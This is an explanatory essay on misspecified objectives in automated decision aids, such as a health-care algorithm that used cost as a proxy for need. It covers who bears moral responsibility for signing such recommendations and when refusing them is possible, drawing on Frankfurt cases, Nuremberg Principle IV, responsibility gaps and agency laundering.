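# Responsibility and the ability to refuse when automated systems pursue the wrong objective

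## What is a misspecified objective, and who can refuse to act on it?

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a score, forecast or recommendation to the person who formally makes a decision. Judges consult decision aids when setting bail, doctors when picking patients for a treatment programme, and insurers and public agencies when sorting claims. Every decision aid needs a goal that a computer can work with, usually a quantity to predict, and that quantity often matches the purpose of the decision only in part. A goal, target or measure that differs from the decision's purpose is a misspecified objective. It makes responsibility hard to assign because the person whose name is on the decision usually did not choose the quantity and may not know what it is.

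The selection of patients for extra care shows how the mismatch arises. Large American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so a health system wants to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, and estimating it for each patient is a hard causal inference problem. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most. Databases do not record need directly either, so the developer of one widely used algorithm used the next year's total medical spending as a measure of need, which insurance claims record precisely.

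The software turned a patient's claims from one year into a risk score for the next. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an academic hospital where a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment in the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary-care doctor received some background data and a prompt to consider whether the programme would help. The doctor had not chosen either of the two substitutions already built into the score, which used need as a proxy for benefit and cost as a proxy for need.

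### Wrong objective, poor prediction, bad data

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that algorithms often predict one thing "while hoping for another", and they call this problem hidden and serious. A second example is policing, which Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan discuss in their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*. Police forces have records of arrests but no full record of crimes, so developers build systems to predict arrests instead. Even a system that could forecast every crime might do little to help a force reduce crime, because officers sent to the right places may simply see more crimes and make more arrests. To decide where to patrol, the force needs to estimate how much patrols deter crime, which requires experiments.

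A system can also have the right target but predict it badly. Human forecasters do this too. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded their expectations about 960 defendants. The correlation between those expectations and actual reoffending 20 years later was about 0.2. Even a good statistical model will misjudge some individuals. An insurer that charges more for red sports cars may be right about their owners on average but wrong about one who drives very well. More data or a better model can reduce these errors, but if the objective is wrong, they only make the score a more accurate measure of the wrong thing.

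Automated systems can also go wrong because their inputs are false or missing. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system for allocating state-funded carers whose form asked about foot problems. An assessor entered that one applicant had none, but the applicant was an amputee. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common bad records are. The researchers fitted simple decision trees to more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They set aside the decisions that no good tree could reproduce, which made up between 2% and 33% of cases depending on the magistrate, and read a sample of those files by hand. Every decision in the sample traced back to a data-entry or form error, to charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or to a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database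 lacked. The trees were research models and were not used to advise anyone, but a decision aid that used the same records would have the same gaps.

The faults differ in how easily someone handling a single case can catch them. An attentive assessor can see that the applicant has lost a foot, much as call screeners in Allegheny County's child-welfare service could use information that a faulty score had missed. A poor prediction eventually shows up when somebody compares the forecasts with the outcomes. A wrong objective may escape both checks, because the help can go to the wrong people even when the file is correct and the forecast is accurate.

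A perfectly accurate system can therefore still be misspecified, because accuracy measures how well the forecasts match the target, not how well the target matches the system's purpose. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that a deployed predictive model works much like a policy intervention, so evaluators should compare what decision-makers do with and without it, and ask whether the resulting decisions are appropriate.

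### The health-care algorithm

Obermeyer and colleagues could examine the fault closely because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, as well as the patients' later outcomes. Outside researchers almost never get all of these. The study's sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

Their main test was calibration. A score R is calibrated across race for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whichever group they belong to:

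E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Judged by cost, which it was built to predict, the algorithm was close to fair. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, and laboratory results on diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and blood pressure also showed worse health among Black patients.

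Both findings can be true because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The sources that Obermeyer and colleagues draw on suggest several reasons, among them transport and work barriers, lower trust in medicine, and doctors' perceptions. Whatever the reasons, a model that correctly predicts spending in such a population must underestimate how ill Black patients are, so predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

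How many Black patients lost a place? The study contains several percentages, and they answer different questions.

| How patients are selected | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Original score, above the 97th percentile | 17.7% |
| The same group after a simulated swap for equal health | 46.5% |
| New model predicting total cost, top group | 14.1% |
| New model predicting avoidable cost, top group | 21.0% |
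| New model predicting active chronic conditions, top group | 26.7% |
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
| Simulated enrolment, random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Simulated enrolment, sickest predicted patients among those with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Simulated enrolment, sickest predicted patients overall | 29.2% |

The increase from 17.7% to 46.5% is the figure in the paper's abstract. To get it, the researchers repeatedly swapped the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below if the White patient was healthier, stopping when the two were equally ill. This measures the disparity in hindsight, using illness counts from the year the score was forecasting, so no hospital could have done it in advance. The change from 14.1% to 26.7% better indicates what a different target would have achieved in practice, because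 those models used the same kind of data as the original and differed from each other only in what they predicted.

A doctor might open the chart of a patient with five chronic conditions and a score at the 70th percentile. Nothing in the chart is false, and the score may be about right as a forecast of spending. The evidence of a fault is that White patients with the same score tend to be healthier, and a single patient's chart doesn't include that comparison. Doctors are even less likely to notice the fault for patients below the 55th percentile, because the system doesn't prompt doctors about them.

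The enrolment figures are consistent with this. The group doctors actually chose was 19.2% Black, against 18.3% if names had been drawn at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may be generous, because their own test found no significant difference between the two figures (P = 0.83). There was room for more case-by-case correction, though. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each level of the score, the group would have been 26.9% Black, as the table shows. That would have undone most of the damage without changing the algorithm, at least in a simulation that leaves out many administrative limits on enrolment. But doctors would have needed a ranking of their patients by predicted illness, which amounts to a second system with a better objective.

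All this describes software from the mid-2010s. Before *Science* published the study in October 2019, the researchers shared their results with the manufacturer, which confirmed them in data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build improvements into a later version. The 84% reduction was measured on stored data and does not establish what any hospital later used.

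The case has since become a standard test for methods of detecting bad targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents one such method, AEquity. Its developers applied it to the choice among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and report that a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased target. If so, the check needs little data, although the developers already knew which answer to expect.

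*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) offers a more pessimistic reading, in which a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. This seems right for checks on the whole population. Patients in the cost model's top group had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 14.8% for the top group of a model that predicted those conditions directly. An evaluator could easily have accepted that difference. The problem became obvious only when someone compared how ill patients from different groups were at the same score.

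On a less charitable account, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan raise, the health system may have wanted to cut costs all along, without caring whose health improved. If so, the target matched the institution's goal, and the goal was objectionable. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, since the programme existed partly to save money. Blame depends on which account is true, and the published evidence does not settle that. If a developer mistook cost for need, that was an error, but if the institution wanted savings and described them to its doctors as care for the sickest, it misled the people who sign.

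### When disagreement with the score is no mistake

Giving extra care to the sickest patients is a single purpose, but many decisions serve several. A person making such a decision can have good reason to depart from a score that is both accurate and relevant. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that a judge passing sentence considers the likelihood of reoffending, the crime itself, the defendant's remorse and society's sense of just deserts. A tool that predicts reoffending covers only the first of these. College admissions officers also have several aims. Ranking applicants only by predicted grades would favour people who choose easy courses, and the officers want students with varied interests who will contribute to the college.

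Economists use the term "omitted payoffs" for the considerations that the prediction leaves out. Suppose two defendants have the same predicted risk and the judge gives the remorseful one a lighter sentence. The judge may have decided both cases correctly, given all the purposes of sentencing, but an evaluator who counts only reoffending will see inconsistency. Developers can try to combine several goals into one target, but someone has to set the weights, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that such composites quickly become unwieldy and rarely get a serious debate.

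A judge who predicts badly could always claim to have been weighing omitted payoffs, meaning goals that the algorithm's objective leaves out. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to assess how credible this claim is in decisions about pre-trial release. One obstacle was that judges might care about racial inequity or about violent crime in particular, while the algorithm predicted only overall crime risk. The other was that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the data cannot directly show that a judge was wrong to jail someone against the algorithm's advice. The researchers addressed this second problem partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

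The algorithm still did better than the judges in their simulation. A release rule built on its predictions could cut crime by up to 24.8% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the share of African Americans and Hispanics in jail could also fall. These results count against explaining the judges' decisions by the omitted goals that the researchers could name. Some judges may have had other reasons, but that defence is weak for bail, because by law the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. Sentencing law recognises more purposes, so a judge's departure from a risk score in sentencing is much weaker evidence about the judge's competence.

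### Who chooses the objective and who can refuse it

The developer builds the system. In the health-care case, this was the manufacturer, which chose cost as the thing to predict. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and sets the decision-maker's working conditions. Here it is a health system, whose cut-offs and prompts are part of those conditions. The decision-maker is the doctor, who formally accepts or rejects the output in a particular case. The affected person is the patient, who may not know that a score exists.

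The developer and deployer choose the objective together, often by defaulting to a quantity they already have data on. By the time it reaches the decision-maker, the objective is usually fixed. Ludwig and Mullainathan trace the failures of algorithms in criminal justice to human choices about how to build and deploy them, and add that existing regulation gives builders and buyers weak incentives to choose well. Others blame the nature of machine learning, citing its biased data and its inability to quantify justice. The first explanation is more useful for questions of responsibility, because it implies that there is always somebody who could have chosen differently.

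"Responsible" has several meanings here, and people who disagree about a case are often using different ones.

- Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an action or outcome.
- Answerability means that others may rightly ask a person to explain and justify an outcome, whether or not that person is at fault.
- Accountability is an institutional relation in which someone must explain a decision to a body that can impose consequences, such as a regulator or a hospital board.
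- Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty.

If the cost label kept a seriously ill patient out of the programme, her doctor may owe her an explanation without deserving blame. The hospital may have to account for its selection rules to a regulator, and a court might order the manufacturer to pay even if nobody there acted badly. Software makes all these responsibilities easy to overlook because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put it, the decision "seems to be made by no one".

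Refusal can apply to a single decision or to a whole system. In an override, the decision-maker departs from the system's output in one case, as when a doctor enrols a patient despite an unremarkable score. System-level refusal means declining to adopt a system, suspending it, or withdrawing from work with it. A hospital can refuse to buy software that ranks patients by cost. A doctor can object to the software or stop taking part, usually at some personal risk.

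At either level, being able to refuse takes more than a formal right. A person needs to know that something is wrong, and to have an alternative to the output, the authority to use it, enough time, and protection from reprisal. The doctors at the hospital in the study had the authority to judge whether a patient belonged in the programme, but they had no sign that the scores were too low for a whole group of their patients. Economists and physicians eventually found the problem by analysing 50,000 records. How far this ignorance excuses the doctor who signed depends on what a person must know and control before blame is fair.

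## When is a person responsible for a decision that a system recommended?

Anyone who signs a wrong recommendation has a short defence available:

1. A person is to blame for a decision only if she knew enough about what she was doing and had enough control over it.
2. The reviewer who signed this decision lacked the knowledge or lacked the control.
3. So the reviewer is not to blame.

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Rudy-Hiller 2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the usual view that moral responsibility requires meeting two conditions, one about control and one about knowledge (the "epistemic" condition). Meeting both is enough to make a person responsible. Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge and what sort of control a person needs. Demanding a lot of either would excuse nearly everyone who works with a decision aid.

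In a hypothetical case, an agency pays for carers to help disabled people at home, and its decision aid recommends weekly hours for each applicant. The developer trained the aid to predict how many hours similar applicants received in the past, but the agency's job is to award the hours people need. In one district, carers were scarce for years and everybody got too few hours, so the aid now recommends too few for new applicants there. Three reviewers in that district each sign a recommendation of 10 hours for an applicant who needs 30.

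Joan cannot see the fault, because people with similar forms always get ten hours in her district and nobody has told her what the aid predicts. Omar has compared his district with others and sees the fault, but his manager would dismiss him for refusing to sign. Ruth has made the same comparison and also sees the fault, and her manager would accept an override without complaint. The defence seems good for Joan, plausible for Omar and hopeless for Ruth. This is roughly right, although Omar's best excuse is not the one in premise 2.

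### What the reviewer has to know

On a first-pass account in Rudy-Hiller's entry, a blameworthy person must be aware of the act under an appropriate description and of its moral significance. For example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill with Mary on it. To be blameworthy, he must know that he is starting the treadmill with Mary on it, or that he is making her fall, and not just that he is pressing a button. Joan knows that she is approving a ten-hour award, but she doesn't know the description that matters, which is that she is leaving someone 20 hours short every week.

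Ignorance is a poor excuse if it is the person's own fault. In *Ethics of ignorance*, Wieland (2020) describes two rival views of when a person is culpable for their ignorance. Volitionists hold that Joan is culpable only if she was aware that she ought to find out more. Attributionists hold that she is culpable whenever her ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Suppose Joan never thought to ask what the aid predicts because she doesn't much care what happens to applicants. Only an attributionist would blame her for not knowing. The volitionist conclusion is hard to accept in an office because it favours reviewers who no longer wonder whether they should find out more.

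In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy-Hiller proposes that volitionists have too narrow an idea of control. In his view, Joan can have the relevant control over what she notices because she has the capacity to notice it, even if she never decided to look away. Her control depends on whether she could have found the fault with the abilities and opportunities she had.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) offers a usable standard based on whether the reviewer had access to evidence against the recommendation. Evidence is accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires, making a full effort, could recognise that it contradicts the recommendation. It is not accessible if the system's design or the workload makes it unreasonably hard for the reviewer to reach. On this account, a reviewer who fails to consult accessible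 evidence is negligent, and the negligence is culpable when the stakes are high.

This standard is hard to apply to a wrong objective. Reading the file more carefully would not help Joan, just as individual charts did not help the hospital doctors whom Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the evidence lies in a comparison across many cases. She could, however, email a colleague to ask what the number predicts. If the answer is "the hours people got before", a reviewer who knows the district can see the problem. The hospital doctors would have been told "next year's spending", which reveals the problem only to someone who also knows that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. So Joan is blameless if the developer keeps the target secret or if the answer would have meant nothing to her. She is somewhat to blame if she had any reason to ask and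 could have got a useful answer.

Many real reviewers are probably somewhere between Joan and Ruth, with a suspicion but no proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports a plausible argument by Rosen that someone who believes an act is wrong cannot excuse herself by saying she did not *know* it was wrong. A reviewer who believes that awards in her district are too low therefore cannot use that excuse, even if she has never seen the figures. If she feels only a vague unease, perhaps she is obliged only to ask.

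Ruth might say that she saw the evidence but trusted the aid more than she trusted herself. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that such deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot check. They also describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few gig workers, but he follows it because it has generally been accurate. They argue that if the decision proves wrong, it was biased no matter how unsure the officer felt, because he knew of a limitation that applied to this applicant. A good track record is a reason to trust a system when one knows of no specific reason to doubt it, but Ruth, like the officer, knew of one.

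### Whether the reviewer needs an alternative

Omar will naturally say he had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this kind of excuse with the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, rejected the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In his first examples, Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. One version of Jones is so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him. Another panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, and Frankfurt agrees that this man is not responsible for the act. A third takes the threat seriously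 and would have given in to it, but acts for the reasons he already had. Frankfurt holds that this Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

One reply is that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt changed the example to answer this. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and watches him make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide otherwise, Black will do whatever it takes to remove that alternative, whether by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but that does not explain why he acted, so it would be strange to excuse him because of it. Frankfurt remarks in a footnote that a machine could take Black's place. He proposes a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible if he acted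 "only because he could not have done otherwise".

Office software could play roughly Black's role in Frankfurt's example. Suppose Ruth's software restores the recommended figure whenever a reviewer changes it, and she doesn't know this. She approves the ten hours because she wants to go home early. The applicant would have received ten hours whatever she did, but on Frankfurt's view that doesn't excuse Ruth, because it played no part in her decision.

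Critics reply that Jones still has a small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains this reply, known as the "flicker of freedom". Black can react only to some earlier sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and whether Jones gives that sign is up to Jones. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* criticizes Frankfurt more harshly, calling his argument a bad one that should not move anybody who starts from the common-sense principle. Its author might be expected to welcome Frankfurt's conclusion, since he is a compatibilist, someone who thinks that responsibility can coexist with determinism.

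Philosophers have not settled this, but it matters less for Ruth than in the thought experiment, because she has more than a flicker of freedom. Even if the software reverses her override, there may still be a record that a reviewer objected, and enough such records could expose the fault. She is responsible for signing, though perhaps not for the applicant's ending up with ten hours, which would have happened anyway.

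Philosophers who side with Frankfurt need a different account of control. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, call theirs "guidance control". A person has it when the action comes from her own way of deciding (her "mechanism") and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Roughly, she must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and there must be at least one situation where a good enough reason would lead her to act differently. The test concerns the process that actually produced the action, so Black's readiness to intervene doesn't affect the result.

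A reviewer who weighs each file has guidance control even if she never overrides the system. If a reviewer clicks "approve" within two seconds whatever the file contains, no fact about the applicant could change her decision, so she can be to blame only for having let herself work that way. Joan's way of deciding responds well to the reasons she can recognise, so she seems to have guidance control, but she could not recognise the one reason that mattered. Some critics use cases like hers against Fischer and Ravizza, and *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* defends their general approach while requiring more responsiveness than they do. Such cases are less of a problem for the defence set out in premises, because Joan can still rely on the knowledge condition.

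Omar easily passes the test of responding to reasons. He understood the reason against signing, weighed it against the risk to his job, and would have refused under a more lenient manager. He had both knowledge and control, so premise 2 is false of him. If he has an excuse, it is that refusing would have required too great a sacrifice, and to judge that excuse one has to compare the sacrifice with the harm.

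### Orders, threats and Nuremberg Principle IV

International criminal law deals with people who faced Omar's problem in far worse circumstances. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission drew up principles from the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Cassese's *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* explains that, under the fourth principle, acting on the order of a government or a superior does not relieve a person of responsibility, provided that "a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The Commission took this proviso from the tribunal's judgment, as the tribunal's charter did not contain it.

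The proviso does not specify what makes a choice possible. The International Law Commission's *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* (1950) records a disagreement during drafting. Brierly said that no country recognised superior orders as a defence to a crime, and El-Khoury answered that under his country's law the order of a chief with the power to enforce it might remove responsibility. A judgment of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal contains a more exact rule, under which duress excuses a subordinate only if obeying does not cause disproportionately greater harm than disobeying would. A subordinate who risks a few days of confinement by refusing therefore has no excuse for killing someone he knows to be innocent. The excuse also ends as soon as the duress stops.

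These rules concern atrocities, and later law has modified them. Under Article 33 of the International Criminal Court's statute, orders can never excuse genocide or crimes against humanity. They can excuse a war crime if the accused had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Cassese notes that the General Assembly never formally adopted the Commission's text. These rules would not apply directly to a benefits office, but the idea of proportion is still relevant there.

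Dismissal is a serious harm, particularly for someone with children to support. Omar probably has an adequate excuse if ten hours of care instead of 30 means an untidy house, but probably not if it means that nobody turns a paralysed man in bed at night, and his excuse weakens with each further award he signs. He may also have less risky options than open refusal, such as telling applicants how to appeal or sending his comparison to an outside inspector. Until he has tried them, he can hardly claim that the threat of dismissal left him no moral choice.

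A recommendation is weaker than an order, so a reviewer has less excuse for following one if the employer really leaves the decision open. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, is more lenient towards people who apply rules that others wrote. In her example, a triage nurse follows hospital guidelines that rate a young woman with chest pain as low-risk, and the woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh holds their writers responsible and clears the nurse, whose professional duty was to follow them. That seems right in this case. Taken literally, though, her view would also clear a nurse who could see that the woman was having a heart attack, and Principle IV suggests why that nurse should not be cleared.

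### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Someone who lacks knowledge or control now may have had it earlier. In *Truth About Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He had no control at the moment of the accident, but he controlled whether he got drunk, and his responsibility traces back to that. Kevin Timpe's *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes a similar view about character, that a man whose act follows inevitably from his character is responsible for it because his many past choices made him that kind of man. The reviewer who approves everything in two seconds may have lost the ability to do the job through thousands of small decisions not to check carefully.

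Dan's blame can be traced to an earlier choice because anyone can foresee what drunk drivers do. Joan's can be traced to her taking the job only if she had some idea then that she would be signing awards based on a number nobody could explain to her. If the agency told her at the interview that she would have 90 seconds per file and no access to the method, she agreed to certify checks she could not carry out. That deserves some blame, though less than knowingly harming an applicant. If she found out only after she started, the relevant choice is her later decision to stay, and, as with Omar, we have to consider what she would lose by leaving. Tracing all blame to accepting a job would go too far, because it would make employees responsible for every fault in every system their employer later bought.

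The same reasoning applies much more strongly to Joan's superiors. The agency's managers chose the system and had the time, staff and bargaining position to ask what it predicted before they signed the contract. The developer picked past hours as the target. Both may have been as unaware of the harm as Joan was, but they could have found out about it far more easily.

### Responsibility gaps

Tracing might also find no responsible person at any level. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) summarises Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that this will sometimes happen with learning machines. Because a learning machine can keep changing its own rules while it operates, its developers and owners cannot predict what it will do, and nobody has enough control over it to take responsibility for the results. Matthias's examples include an elevator that adapts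 to patterns of use and strands an executive who is late for a meeting, a lung cancer diagnosis system that alarms healthy people with false positives, and a toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Each case leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems fitting although no person meets the conditions for it.

A wrong objective is unlikely to create such a gap. The toy does harm because of something it learned after leaving the factory. At the home-care agency, and at the hospital that ranked patients by cost, somebody chose the target before the learning began, and the harm came from accurate predictions of the wrong thing. Whoever chose the target may still be blameless if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the effect, but that would be an ordinary innocent mistake of the kind people also make without machines.

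Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, name Tigard, Königs, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp among the philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps exist. One sceptical argument holds that whoever decided to deploy the system is responsible for what follows, as the drunk driver is, because that choice was under their control. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that in the relevant cases either somebody is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless, so there is no gap. Munch and colleagues reply that if those who choose a system were always fully responsible for its decisions, it would be puzzling that so many people believe in gaps. This is weak evidence, since many people may be wrong, and Munch and colleagues leave the question open. Calling the harm blameless also offers little to an applicant who is 20 hours short, unless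 someone can owe her an answer without being at fault.

Another response is to design systems that prevent responsibility gaps. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have "meaningful human control" over a system when it meets two conditions they adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's work.

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
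- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a human to take the final action. A decision aid for home care that responds to the care provided in the past instead of need fails the tracking condition even if a reviewer signs every award, and hiring more reviewers like Joan wouldn't fix that. It also fails the tracing condition if the developer understands only the model and the agency understands only the purpose. The proposal is a better guide to building and buying systems than to blaming people afterwards, because a failure of control doesn't by itself identify who should have prevented it.

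Munch and colleagues argue that responsibility gaps can have some value. They imagine a government that can let either officials or an AI system decide who gets financial aid, where both would make the same number and kinds of errors. When an official wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant goes without money and the official becomes responsible for wrongdoing. This is bad for the official because blame, punishment and guilt may follow. Drawing on Victor Tadros, they hold that being a wrongdoer is also bad in itself. For example, a father who learns that his daughter and another person are in hospital after a fight, in which one attacked and the other acted in self-defence, has reason to hope that his daughter was not the attacker, even if nobody will ever find out. If being a wrongdoer makes a life go worse, the government has one reason to prefer the AI system, since no official does wrong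 when the system errs.

Munch and colleagues claim only that this is one reason, which others may outweigh. One objection is that automation also deprives officials of the good of deciding rightly. Munch and colleagues answer with the example of someone who screens job applications. She could handle two and get both right, or handle four, get three right and reject the last out of racial prejudice. If a right decision earns ten points and a wrong one loses ten, both options total 20, yet most people would prefer the first. Doing wrong therefore seems to count for more than doing right.

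Their argument is most persuasive for someone like Joan. They point out that officials who, through no fault of their own, have only limited or misleading information may suffer far more than they deserve for the resulting wrongs. An agency that cannot give Joan the means to check a recommendation could at least stop making her sign it. But they assume equal errors of the same kinds, and so set aside the worst effect of a misspecified objective, which is that a single decision aid shortchanges the whole district in the same way. Officials who judge for themselves will tend to make various mistakes, and some will catch what others miss. Applicants would also lose a person they could ask for reasons.

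### Institutions that hide behind a system

An institution may find it convenient if nobody seems responsible. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's own responsibility by handing a task to a technology or process. Their model case is the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. The chair could do it alone but would face angry colleagues, and so appoints a committee of people who already want it gone and afterwards points to the committee's decision. On their definition, an institution launders its agency when five things are true:

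1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It gives a person, process or system a causal role in that area.
3. It credits that person, process or system, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for outcomes for which it is morally responsible.

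The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A chair who appoints a committee out of a commitment to democratic government is not laundering, even if the chair knows how the committee will vote, because setting up the committee is then the only act that needs explaining.

Houston's school district used software with the wrong objective to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software, EVAAS, scores teachers from their pupils' test results, and the district defended it as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that such a measure can still be a poor guide to what a teacher contributes. They cite a 2014 statement by the American Statistical Association that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores such models use. The district told teachers it was dismissing them for being ineffective, which the scores could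 not establish. Teachers also could not easily check their scores, because the scores were so interdependent that recalculating one meant recalculating them all.

Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with the case of Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin. The judge who sentenced him had considered his score from COMPAS, a tool that assesses the risk of reoffending. The state's Supreme Court found no error, because the judge had explained that other, independent factors supported the sentence. It also prohibited courts from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. In their view, this kept responsibility with the judge, so no laundering took place. That may be too generous, because requiring a judge to state independent reasons doesn't ensure that those reasons led to the sentence. Rubel and colleagues concede that the judge might have been confabulating, finding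 reasons of his own for a conclusion that came from the score.

An organization can use even the idea of a responsibility gap for laundering. Suppose the maker of Matthias's toy never fully tested whether it could knock over a small child. If the company then says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the injury, it diverts attention from its decision to sell the toy. An organization can use a human reviewer in the same way. The home-care agency can truthfully say that a trained professional approves every award, which credits Joan with a check she cannot perform. She then risks becoming what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. The managers may sincerely believe in the check, and Rubel and colleagues leave open how far laundering has to be intentional.

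### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Whether people in Joan's position feel responsible is a separate question, and Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested it with a simulation in *Don't blame me*. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos in which an autonomous delivery drone got into trouble. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine videos, the right action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on seven-point scales.

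People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in each of the groups with two, four or six actions, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. They made better decisions than everyone else, which is unsurprising because the AI had in effect decided for them. Cutting the options from six to two did not measurably improve decisions. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. The result for the AI is unclear because the abstract reports no change, while the results section reports a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

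What these participants felt does not settle who was responsible. They took part online, presumably had little experience of flying drones, and made choices that had no real consequences. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the final round, whether they had six actions or one, yet participants with more actions felt more responsible for it. Some of them may have been thinking of crashes they had caused by choosing badly in earlier rounds, which would explain part of the difference.

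Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as users keep a meaningful choice, but they note that designers could abuse this by leaving a pseudo-choice, an option that makes no difference to the outcome. They argue that oversight is then neither effective nor morally responsible. The option to reject every action was probably a pseudo-choice, since it could not have saved the drone. If the result carries over to offices, the home-care agency could let Joan choose between nine hours and ten, and she might believe the decision had been hers.

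## Why do people follow recommendations they could refuse?

A reviewer can have the right to reject a recommendation and still have almost no influence over the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In companies, different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

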